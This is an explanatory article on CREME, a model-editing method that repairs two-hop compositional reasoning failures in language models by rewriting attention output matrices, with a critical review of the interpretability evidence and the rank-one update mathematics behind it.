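# CREME, a method for repairing two-hop reasoning in language models by editing attention weights

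## Two-hop questions and how to recognise a composition failure

CREME (Correcting Compositional Reasoning via Model Editing) is a method for repairing one kind of wrong answer in a large language model by changing a small part of the model's weights. Li, Jiang and colleagues introduced it in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). An unrelated later method, also called CREME, makes code-writing models less sensitive to typos in a prompt. Liu, Yang and colleagues describe it in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (2025).

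Li and colleagues study wrong answers to two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence. To answer "What is the nationality of the author of *Misery*?", the model has to get from *Misery* to Stephen King and then from King to the United States. King, whom the question never mentions, is the bridge entity, meaning the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. If we write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, a two-hop question joins $(s_1, r_1, o_1)$ to $(s_2, r_2, o_2)$, where $o_1 = s_2$. The bridge entity is $o_1$ and the final answer is $o_2$. The second-hop question is the single-fact question that names the bridge entity, here "What is the nationality of Stephen King?"

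A composition failure occurs when a model answers both single-hop questions correctly but gets the two-hop question wrong. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical case in which a model has learned that X is married to Y and then learns that X has become president, but still cannot name the president's spouse. A model that writes out its steps can write down the bridge and then read it back. CREME deals with models that answer at once, so the bridge has to be represented inside the network.

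### Looking inside the model

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, the hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B, the larger of the two models in the study, that vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The smaller model, OpenAlpaca-3B, has 26 layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector it receives:

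$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ comes from the attention module, which moves information between tokens (each token can draw on itself and earlier tokens), and $m_l$ comes from the MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. The attention module ends by multiplying its result by an output matrix, $W_O$, which CREME edits.

The model predicts its answer from the last token of the prompt. In "The nationality of the author of *Misery* is", that token is "is", so the information about Stephen King and his nationality must reach the hidden state of "is" by the final layer. The model then multiplies this hidden state by another matrix, $W_u$, to get a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

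The logit lens, a tool that the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this last step early. It takes the hidden state after some middle layer $l$ and converts it as if the model had to answer there and then:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(h_l W_u), \qquad L(h_l, T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k \in T} p_l[k]$$

$T$ is the set of tokens that spell the target, such as "Stephen King", and $L$ is the mean of their probabilities. Li and colleagues average over all the tokens because using only the first, as other researchers do, would give "United Kingdom" and "United States" the same value. The probabilities all come from one distribution, so a target of two different tokens can never score above 0.5, and values for long and short names are not quite comparable. A token with no support at all has a probability near 1/32,000, or about 0.00003.

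Li and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is only approximate. A high value is good evidence that the hidden state points towards the target, but a low value is weaker evidence that the information is missing, since it may be in a form that $W_u$ does not pick up or at a different token.

### Collecting the failures

The questions come from a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues introduced in *MQuAKE* (2023). It tests knowledge editing by checking whether changing a fact in a model also changes the answers that depend on it. Its commonly used subset has 1,000 cases each of two, three and four hops, with three wordings per case, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025). Li and colleagues used the 1,000 two-hop cases, each with the two-hop question in several wordings, both single-hop questions, the bridge entity and the final answer.

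Li and colleagues then put these questions to both models. Each prompt began with eight worked examples, so that the model would give only the answer instead of adding conversational text or repeating the question. They removed any example with the same answer as the question being tested, since the model could have copied it. They kept the items where the model got both single hops right but the two-hop question wrong.

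In the code, which the first author released as *Understanding and Patching Compositional Multihop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an item counts as a failure only if the model answers all three wordings of the question incorrectly. This is sensible because some of the wordings are poor. One of the three for *Misery* asks which writer has the same citizenship as its author, but the expected answer is a country. The rule also makes the test more lenient than one that allows a single wording, so the failure rates of the two are not directly comparable. The generation settings include random sampling, so a borderline item could pass in one run and fail in the next.

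To select failures, Li and colleagues used questions ("What is the nationality of the author of *Misery*?"). For most of the later experiments, including the edit, they used fill-in prompts ("The nationality of the author of *Misery* is"), which are usual in model-editing research. A model that fails on the question can do better on the fill-in prompt, which affects how to interpret the edit's scores.

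### The error types

Li and colleagues found three recurring types of failure and split the last, the hasty answer, into two. The examples and shares below are for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Error type | Share | What the prompt asks for | Bridge entity | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 15% | Nationality of the singer of "I Feel Love" | Donna Summer | United Kingdom or Italy | United States |
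| Incomplete reasoning | 36% | Head of state of the artist ORLAN's country | France | France | Emmanuel Macron |
| Hasty answer I | 14% | Capital of the country that the song "Work from Home" comes from | United States | Los Angeles or New York | Washington, D.C. |
| Hasty answer II | 12% | Home country of Giorgio Chinaglia's sport | association football | Italy | England |

For each of these prompts, they plotted the logit-lens values of the bridge and the final answer at the last token, layer by layer. Alongside, they plotted the same curves for the second-hop question, which the model answers correctly, to show what a successful run looks like.

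In the distortion example, the curve for Donna Summer stays at about the level of a random token in every layer. The model still produces a country, so it has identified the type of answer required, but not the person whose nationality it should give.

In incomplete reasoning, the bridge appears in the middle layers, but more weakly than in the healthy run. The signal for France stays too weak for the model to retrieve Macron, and the model outputs France instead. Li and colleagues also show a prompt that the model answers correctly, where the bridge's peak matches the one in the second-hop run.

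In the first kind of hasty answer, the bridge, "United States", appears only at the last layer, so no layers remain to turn the country into its capital. Li and colleagues take the answers, two famous American cities, as a sign that the model did get as far as the country. But that reading does not fit well with their own curve. If the country appears only at the end, the model may have gone straight from the song to a city it associates with the song, and this example would then be closer to the shortcut in the last row.

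That shortcut is the best supported of the four diagnoses. Chinaglia was a footballer known for his Italian nationality. "Association football" appears in the curves for this prompt, but at a much lower peak than in the healthy run. Li and colleagues dropped the sport from the prompt and plotted "the home country of Giorgio Chinaglia" against the answer "Italy". The curves matched those of the full two-hop prompt well, as one would expect if the model skips the sport and answers a simpler question about the man.

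The four shares add up to 77% of the 200 two-hop examples that Li and colleagues examined, so almost a quarter fall outside the scheme. More importantly, the types describe wrong answers, while the internal signs in the curves come from single examples. Even if 36% of the errors resemble answering "France" instead of "Macron", this doesn't show that 36% have a weak bridge.

A missing bridge also may not always mean that composition has failed. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) applied the logit lens to two-hop items that a newer model, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, answers correctly. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite was clearly visible in the middle layers. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it answered correctly even though the lens did not show the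 director. Across tasks, the strength of the bridge explained only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). The absence of Donna Summer is therefore a clue to what went wrong with "I Feel Love", but a bridge can also be missing when a model answers correctly.

### When the bridge appears

Li and colleagues also averaged the curves over their whole dataset. In LLaMA-2-7B, the curve for the bridge peaks in the middle layers, the curve for the final answer peaks some layers later, and both then decline. The order is the same for the second-hop questions. This is consistent with the model finding King first and his nationality afterwards.

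The averaged curves show when each peak occurs but not how high it is, because Li and colleagues rescaled the values so that each curve runs from 0 to 1. A bridge with a peak probability of one in a thousand therefore looks the same as one with a peak of one half, although the diagnosis of incomplete reasoning depends on that difference. The averages also pool the questions that the model gets right with those it gets wrong. The pattern is fainter in OpenAlpaca-3B, where the peaks are scattered over the middle layers from one question to the next and partly flatten in the average, so Li and colleagues also show the curves of a single case in which the order is visible.

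All of these curves come from the last token, but a bridge can form at other tokens. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. They found the bridge at the token for the first relation, before the second relation appeared in the prompt. They also found a failure that the scheme above does not include. When a fact had never served as a second hop in training, the lower layers built the bridge correctly, but the upper layers could not use it. The curves also do not show whether the final answer in LLaMA-2-7B depends on the bridge at all, which has to be tested with interventions.

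### How common the failures are

Press and colleagues gave the problem its usual name, the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions a model answers wrongly among those where it answers both single hops correctly. They tested the GPT-3 family and found a gap of about 40%. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models with four tasks, two of them factual. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion), which did no better than the 70-billion model. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, had a gap of 18%.

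Figures like these can overstate a model's ability to reason in two hops, because a shortcut sometimes leads to the right answer. Someone with only a vague idea that *Misery* is an American book will get its author's nationality right without thinking of King. Khandelwal and Pavlick's material includes a chain from the Toyota Alphard (a car) to Toyota (the company) to Toyota (the city where the company has its headquarters). A correct answer there is no evidence of two hops. Researchers have therefore started to build tests that rule out such shortcuts.

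The most recent measurement is from Detkov and colleagues, in October 2026. They drew chains of facts from Wikidata and removed every chain in which the start links directly to the end, or in which an earlier name contains a later one. They tested each model with written reasoning switched off, and only on chains where it knew every fact. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions correctly, a gap of 36–63%. When the prompt included the same facts under invented names, mixed with sixteen decoy chains, the models answered every two-hop question correctly. These models evidently have trouble drawing on memory twice in a row, and much less trouble following two steps.

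Even the easier version is hard for smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models of up to 8 billion parameters, about the size of LLaMA-2-7B, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt stated three birth years and three "same year as" relations, then asked for a birth year that could be found by following one of those relations. Guessing gives 33% accuracy. The best models reached about 50%, but they lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt.

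Testing with invented facts is the strictest way to exclude shortcuts, because the answer cannot have appeared in a model's original training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes such a test with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. After training on made-up facts, the models could not combine two of them, but they could combine a made-up fact with a real one. This result contradicts the blanket claim that models cannot compose facts, and it suggests that facts learned in brief extra training behave differently from facts learned in the original training.

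The largest commercial models have improved quickly at two-hop questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that join unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year found by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. The last two models were helped by filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, and scored 17% and 46% without it. Greenblatt tested knowledge of the single facts only on Claude Opus 4.5, so GPT-4 may have scored low partly because it lacked some of them. He also estimates a chance of a little under 10% that hidden reasoning substantially inflated Gemini's result.

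Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manages four or five hops with no written steps, against two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate comes from an informal test with 24 handwritten prompts. One prompt asks the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Astra answered it correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it is looped, meaning that it sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once and can look up a fact held in the early layers on a later pass. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, where a looped version of their transformer learned the combinations that the ordinary one never did. In LLaMA-2-7B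 and OpenAlpaca-3B each layer runs once per token, so if the bridge arrives only at the last layer, no later layer can use it.

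## Locating the fault in the middle layers

Li and colleagues changed hidden states and module outputs during a run and measured the effect on the final answer, because the order in which the bridge and the final answer peak does not prove that one leads to the other. They first tested whether the answer depends on the bridge, then looked for the modules responsible.

### Erasing the bridge

The erasure test removes the bridge from the hidden state of the last token, at one layer at a time. For the *Misery* prompt it has four steps:

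1. Take the hidden state $h_l$ after layer $l$ and compute its token scores (logits), $v_l = h_l W_u$.
2. Write a second list of scores, $v_l^*$, which is the same except that the tokens of "Stephen King" get the lowest score in the list.
3. Solve back for a hidden state $h_l^*$ that would produce this second list.
4. Put $h_l^*$ in place of $h_l$, let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the probability of "United States" falls.

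In symbols, let $\Delta v = v_l^* - v_l$ be the requested change in scores, $L$ the last layer, and $W_u^{+}$ the pseudoinverse of $W_u$, a matrix that gives the closest solution when no exact one exists:

$$h_l^* = h_l + \Delta v\,W_u^{+}, \qquad E_l = p_L[o_2] - p_L^{*}[o_2]$$

A positive $E_l$ means that the final answer's probability fell. As a control, Li and colleagues erased the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Erasing the bridge had a clear effect in layers 15–20 of both models, while erasing random tokens had almost none in any layer. They conclude that the bridge in these layers helps cause the final answer.

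The erasure is only approximate. Step 3 has 32,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns, so usually no hidden state satisfies them all, and the formula gives the least-squares solution. Li and colleagues do not calculate how close this solution comes, but the matrix sizes allow a rough estimate. The actual change in scores is the requested change multiplied by the projection matrix $P = W_u^{+}W_u$, whose diagonal entries average 4,096/32,000, or about 0.13. A request to lower an average token's score by 10 points would therefore lower it by only about 1.3, and about 87% of the actual change (in squared terms) would fall on other tokens.

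Some of that spill may reach "United States" and lower the answer's probability without any reasoning being involved. Li and colleagues saw small drops of this kind. They attributed them to numerical error in the matrix inversion and added a correction, which solves for a second adjustment to raise the final answer's score again. But a least-squares fit produces such drops even with exact arithmetic. The correction goes through the same fit, so it restores only part of what the answer lost.

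The random tokens are a weak control for this problem. Erasing "France" from a prompt about the head of state of ORLAN's country may weaken everything associated with France, including Macron, whether or not the model was using France as a step. A stricter control, which Li and colleagues did not try, would erase a word that is just as close to Macron but is not the bridge, such as "Paris".

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that trained the eight-layer transformers, repeated the erasure on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They tuned their correction until the answer's probability at the altered layer returned to its original value, and still found the effect in layers 17–19. They also tried single-hop prompts such as "The capital of Spain is", where erasing "Spain" at the last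 token made little difference beyond the input layer. Spain and Madrid are as closely related in that prompt as in a two-hop one, so association alone should have produced an effect in both. This comparison is the best evidence that the test detects a real dependence on the bridge, though it is imperfect because "Spain" starts with a lower score in the single-hop run, so erasing it changes less.

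It is unclear how strongly the answer depends on the bridge, because Li and colleagues set negative effects to zero and rescaled each item's effects to run from 0 to 1 across the layers before averaging. An item whose answer lost a hundredth of a percentage point therefore counts as much as one whose answer lost half its probability. They also used the whole dataset, including questions the models answer correctly, so the test shows where the bridge matters in general rather than where failures begin.

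### Swapping modules between two runs

For the module swap, Li and colleagues used only the failures. They ran the two-hop prompt ("The nationality of the author of *Misery* is") and the second-hop prompt ("The nationality of Stephen King is"), and stored the output of every attention module and MLP in both. They then repeated the two-hop run with one output replaced by its counterpart from the second-hop run. The effect of a swap is the rise in the probability of the correct answer. For the attention output $a_l$ and its counterpart $\hat{a}_l$, this is

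$$p(o_2 \mid a_l \leftarrow \hat{a}_l) - p(o_2)$$

They did this at every layer for two positions, the last token and the end of the phrase that stands for the bridge ("the author of *Misery*"). The largest gain came from attention at the last token, around layers 18 and 19, which lie within the range from the erasure test. Li and colleagues infer that attention there gathers the bridge and uses it, so CREME edits attention in these layers.

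The peak at layers 18–19 represents roughly layers 16 to 21, because each swap in the published results covered a window of six layers, although Li and colleagues say that a window of two is enough. They also rescaled the effects separately for each item, so the results do not show how many wrong answers the best swap would have corrected.

A more serious problem, which Li and colleagues do not discuss, is that both prompts have the same correct answer. By layer 18 of the second-hop run, attention at "is" may already be retrieving "United States" from the token "King". Copying that attention output into the failing run would then supply the answer directly, raising the probability of "United States" even if that run never represented King.

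The evidence is mixed on whether the swap delivers the bridge or the answer. In Li and colleagues' logit-lens curves for second-hop prompts, which name the bridge as their subject, the bridge peaks at the last token in the middle layers, so the swap could be passing it on. Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens, to GPT-J, but found no significant peak for the subject in single-hop runs. They argue that the model does not need to build up the subject at the last token when the prompt already names it. If LLaMA-2-7B works the same way, the second-hop run contains little of the bridge at that position, and the swap mostly delivers the answer or facts close to it.

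The prompt "The spouse of Stephen King is" has the same bridge entity but a different answer, so using it as the source could settle whether the effect comes from the bridge or the answer. If attention output from that run also made "United States" more likely in the *Misery* prompt, King would be the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues did not run this control.

### Where the bridge forms

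Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied the same model, LLaMA-2-7B, with a different tool in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). Their prompts have the form "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that the model could still answer with either the starting name or the first relation deleted, which removed many of the questions it could answer by a shortcut. They took 388 questions that the model answered correctly and 351 composition failures from the rest.

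Biran and colleagues read the hidden states with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model describe it. This prompt lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder. If the model fills the placeholder with "John Lennon", the inserted state contained information about him. Patchscopes can detect a name in early layers where the logit lens does not yet rank it highly. The table gives the share of cases in which Patchscopes detected each name and the average layer at which it first did so.

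| Name | Position | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | End of the first-hop phrase | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 |
| Bridge | Last token | 41%, layer 15.3 | 36%, layer 16.4 |
| Final answer | Last token | 73%, layer 16.2 | 47%, layer 17.5 |

The bridge thus forms about ten layers before the place that CREME edits, and at a different token. This is compatible with the module swap. Only attention can carry Lennon from "*Imagine*" to "is". But the timing adds to the doubt about what the swap delivers, because by layers 18–19 a successful run usually has the final answer at the last token already. (The layer averages in each row cover only the cases where the name was readable, so the gap of one layer between bridge and answer is not a measured delay.)

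In almost half of the failures, Biran and colleagues could read the correct answer from the last token at some layer. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since the team tried many layers and sampled three continuations each time. If most are real, the model often completes the second hop in these cases, but a competing word displaces the result before the final layer.

Biran and colleagues also looked at which modules push the predicted word to the top of the vocabulary. In the correct cases, MLPs did so 33% of the time and attention 26%, both at around layer 25. The module swap had its largest effect several layers earlier, before the predicted word reaches the top, so the two results are consistent.

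### Why the second hop fails

Biran and colleagues suspect that the model resolves the first hop too late. A transformer stores facts in particular layers, and if the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that store facts about his marriage, it can no longer look up the marriage. They tested this with back-patching, in which they took a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. This produced the correct answer in 41% of LLaMA-2-7B's failures when they patched the end of the first-hop phrase, and in 42% when they patched the last token.

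These figures count a question as rescued if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and the experimenter has to know the answer to tell which pair works. Biran and colleagues therefore present back-patching as analysis rather than a practical method. It does show that many failing runs contain enough information to answer the question but have too few layers left to process it.

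Blocking attention from the first-hop phrase to the last token, and reading the updates that arrive there, revealed another difference in timing. In correct runs, important information first moved to the last token at about layer 13 on average. In failures it did so at about layer 8, slightly before the bridge became readable, so the information may have been an unfinished result. However, in the failures any change in the generated text counted as a sign of important information, and this looser criterion could itself make the transfer appear earlier.

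Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, give a different explanation for the same model. They used 568 prompts about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge is Maria and the answer is Leopold. Of three candidates, the model ranked the correct answer highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge in 42.4%, and the person reached by skipping the first relation (here Constanze, Mozart's own spouse) in 5.3%.

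They then traced which layers and positions contributed to the highest-scoring name. When that name was the bridge, "Maria", the last token was drawing heavily on the upper layers at the word "mother". A model processes text from left to right, so its state at "mother" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "'s spouse is". In the upper layers, that state already favours "Maria". When attention copies it to the last token at around layer 28, only three or four layers are left to get from Maria to her husband. Those layers raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied state raises the score of "Maria" even more.

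This conflicts with the diagnosis of incomplete reasoning, the error in which the model answers "France" instead of "Macron". Li and colleagues attribute that error to a bridge that is too weak, while Yu and colleagues attribute it to one that is too strong. Both could be right about different layers, if the bridge is too weak around layer 18 to start the second hop and so strong around layer 28 that it blocks that hop's result. The wording of the prompts also matters. Li and colleagues and Biran and colleagues mostly use the form "the spouse of the mother of Mozart", which puts both relations before the name, so the model has already processed them when it reaches "Mozart". In the possessive form, it resolves "Mozart's mother" before it reaches "spouse".

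Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called back attention, which resembles a trained version of back-patching. After a first pass, an added attention module lets a low layer draw on the hidden states of higher layers at any earlier position, and the model then runs again. They added the module to layer 6 of four models and trained only the module. On Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8%, and the other three models improved by similar amounts. They compared each model with the original model without this training, so some of the gain may come from training on this kind of question. In the Mozart example, the module learned to copy layers 27–30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last token, where their account says the information is needed.

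### Answers that appear before the bridge

All of these explanations assume that the model finds the bridge before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-hop questions was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge was readable at its own phrase (layer 5.6). For two-hop questions, the bridge came first on average, as expected, at layer 4.6, and the answer followed at layer 10.1.

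Individual questions vary considerably around these averages. Among 258 two-hop questions where both names were readable, the answer still came first in 37% of cases, against 70% for four hops. Readings from such early layers are noisy, because a model that produces a random country will sometimes produce the right one. But the answer still came first in the four-hop averages after Liu and colleagues filtered out the continuations least related to the question. They suggest that the model recalls likely answers directly from the question's wording, alongside any step-by-step reasoning. This is consistent with the hasty answers that skip the bridge. It also means that even among correct answers to two-hop questions, a sizeable minority may depend little on the sequence that the module swap is meant to repair.

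### What the deeper MLPs do

Zhang and colleagues argue that the deeper MLPs turn the bridge entity into the final answer if attention brings it to the last token. In a single-hop prompt, the model retrieves facts in shallow MLPs at the subject's own token. In a two-hop prompt, however, the subject of the second fact arrives only at the last token, after the shallow MLPs have already run.

The paper's direct test of this claim is flawed. The test erases the bridge from one MLP's output and then measures the final answer's probability in that same output. The probability fell in layers 17–21, but no computation takes place between the change and the measurement. The target scores leave the answer's tokens unchanged, so the drop can only be a side effect of the least-squares fit and is not evidence that the MLP retrieved anything.

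Zhang and colleagues' editing experiments are more convincing. They used an existing method, PMET, to change facts in the shallow MLPs of GPT-J, for example making Hartford the capital of Spain. The model gave the new answer to 64% of two-hop questions that used the changed fact as the first hop, but only 3% of those that used it as the second. The model must therefore retrieve the second fact by some route that the shallow edit did not reach. In a separate comparison, a further edit with two-hop prompts raised multi-hop accuracy from 16% to 28% when applied to deeper MLPs, but brought no gain when applied to shallow ones.

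The attention result doesn't rule out a role for deep MLPs. In Li and colleagues' swap, MLPs at the last token mattered less than attention, but this is poor evidence that they are unimportant, because the replacements came from second-hop runs. In those runs, the model can look up the fact earlier, at the name "Stephen King", so the last-token MLPs may contribute little even if a two-hop run relies on them.

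### Attention heads that carry the bridge

An attention module consists of many heads that work in parallel, and two studies from 2026 looked for the individual heads involved. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) examined 100 two-hop cases in GPT-2 Large. They corrupted the prompt by changing its subject, restored one component at a time, and measured how much this helped the model recover the bridge and the final answer. Heads that mainly helped with the bridge tended to sit in earlier layers than those that mainly helped with the answer, though many helped with both. But they measured the effect on the bridge using the first-hop question, where the model has to produce the bridge as its answer, so they did not show that the same heads carry the bridge through a two-hop prompt, where the model does not state it.

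Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Bridge Routing Heads*, using much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They scored each head by adding its importance for the first-hop question to its importance for the two-hop question, then subtracting its importance for the second-hop question. The subtraction penalises heads that only help produce the final answer once the prompt names the bridge, a confound that the module swap does not rule out. After testing each head further, they kept 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's as general "bridge routing heads", active in all five languages they studied.

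Replacing the output of these heads with an average value lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.84 to 2.07, depending on the model and language, which left roughly 43% to 13% of the original probability. The effect was 39 to 89 times that of disabling random heads in the same layers. On questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language, doubling the heads' output corrected 37–52% of the failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. The heads cluster in layers 14–38 in Llama and layers 47–57 in Qwen, out of 80 in each. Layers 18–19 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 are closer in relative depth to Qwen's cluster, so the position of this step seems to vary from model to model.

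These results support the view that middle-layer attention carries the bridge, but they do not show that failures start there. Kim and colleagues found that the size of the general heads' output differed by only about 1% between successful and failing runs, although the output may have pointed in the wrong direction when the model failed. Amplifying a component that works correctly can compensate for a fault elsewhere, and the same may be true of replacing its output or editing its weights.

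## Making the edit

The module swap replaces an attention output during a single run. CREME makes this change permanent by editing the output matrix $W_O$ so that the attention module produces roughly the second-hop run's output whenever the model processes the failing prompt.

### The procedure

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective whose creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. LLaMA-2-7B gives France as the creator's country, which is the shortcut error. The repair has five steps:

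1. Run the two-hop prompt, "The country that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin belongs to is", and record the vector that enters $W_O$ at the last token. This is the key, $k_*$.
2. Run a second-hop prompt, such as "The country that Edgar Allan Poe belongs to is", and record the vector that leaves $W_O$ at the last token. This is the value, $v_*$.
3. Repeat both runs with random tokens in front of the prompts, then average the keys and average the values.
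4. Change $W_O$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while its outputs for ordinary text move as little as possible.
5. Do the same in the neighbouring layers. The main experiments edit six consecutive layers, the same window as in the module swap.

The key is the concatenated outputs of all the attention heads, before $W_O$ is applied. The CREME paper's introduction gives $W_q$ as the source of $v_*$. This must be a mistake, because the edit has to reproduce an output of $W_O$, and the method section names $W_O$.

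The averaging in step 3 and the rewriting in step 4 come from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing single facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. The random tokens are there because the same words give a slightly different key in each context. When Meng and colleagues left them out, ROME's overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

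In LLaMA-2-7B, each $W_O$ has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, so six of them make up roughly 1.5% of the model. Editing one layer changes the hidden states that reach the next, so a key recorded there before the edit no longer quite matches the one that arrives. Li and colleagues do not specify whether they record each key again after editing the layer below.

### The output matrix as a memory

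The rewriting step treats $W_O$ as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in the attention calculation. Any matrix can be treated this way. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same idea to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

Write $W$ for $W_O$ before the edit and $W'$ for the matrix after it. In Li and colleagues' notation, the value for a key $k$ is $W^T k$. Let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text and the columns of $V$ the values that $W$ now returns for them. The edit looks for the $W'$ that solves

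$$\text{minimise } \|W'^T K - V\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'^T k_* = v_*$$

The first expression is the sum of the squared changes in the outputs for ordinary text. The constraint ensures that the memory stores the new pair.

To solve this, let $C = KK^T$. The original matrix already fits its own outputs, so it satisfies $CW = KV^T$. Adding the constraint, with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, changes the condition to $CW' = KV^T + k_*\Lambda^T$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $C(W' - W) = k_*\Lambda^T$, and therefore

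$$W' = W + (C^{-1}k_*)\,\Lambda^T$$

Putting this into the constraint gives $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W^T k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the output the edit should produce and the matrix's current output. The denominator is a single number that scales the correction so that the output for $k_*$ changes by exactly that gap.

Li and colleagues print the formula with an extra transpose, $(C^{-1}k_*)^T\Lambda^T$, which is undefined because it multiplies one row vector by another. The version above is Meng and colleagues' formula, rearranged to fit Li and colleagues' notation.

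$C$ records which directions are common among the keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors, taken from every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also used Wikipedia text. Because $C^{-1}$ appears in both the update and the denominator of $\Lambda$, multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the edit, so $C$ can be an average over the sample instead of a sum. Every later edit to the same layer can reuse the estimate.

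### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys have only two entries and $W$ is the identity matrix, so every key comes out unchanged. Let $C$ have 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first direction is more common in ordinary text than the second. The failing prompt has the key $k_* = (1, 1)$, which the edit should map to $v_* = (1, 2)$.

Here $C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac12, 1)$. The gap between the desired and the current output is $(0, 1)$, the denominator is $\tfrac12 + 1 = \tfrac32$, and so $\Lambda = (0, \tfrac23)$. The edited matrix is

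$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac23\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \tfrac13\\ 0 & \tfrac53\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (1, 0), the common direction | (1, 0) | (1, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| (0, 1), the rare direction | (0, 1) | (0, 5/3) | 2/3 |
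| (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | 0 |

The edit disturbs the common direction half as much as the rare one. If $C$ were the identity, both would move by 1/2, and the total squared disturbance, with the common direction counted twice, would be 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the edit above.

### What happens to other prompts

The table also shows that every shift is in the second entry. This holds for any edit of this kind, because the output for an arbitrary key $k$ becomes

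$$W'^T k = W^T k + \big[(C^{-1}k_*)^T k\big]\,\Lambda$$

The expression in square brackets is a single number, the overlap between $k$ and $C^{-1}k_*$. The edit therefore moves every output along the same vector $\Lambda$. The overlap determines how far the output moves, and a negative overlap reverses the direction. The key and the value come from the last token, but $W_O$ processes every token of every prompt, so the shift can occur anywhere in a text.

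In the Dupin case, $\Lambda$ points from the attention output of the failing run towards that of the Poe run. A reworded version of the question should have a similar key and so receive most of the correction. A question about the city where Dupin's creator died may receive part of it, but that would help only if the correction encodes Poe rather than the United States, and the module swap did not establish which it encodes.

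A question about an unrelated singer's nationality could also have an overlapping key, since it too ends in "is" and asks for a country. The edit would then push the model towards whatever separates the Poe run from the Dupin run, possibly including "American". $C$ gives only limited protection. It reflects general Wikipedia text, which contains very few prompts about nationality, so the minimisation puts little weight on preserving the output for them. It also limits changes to the output of only one matrix, and a small change there could still alter the model's final answer.

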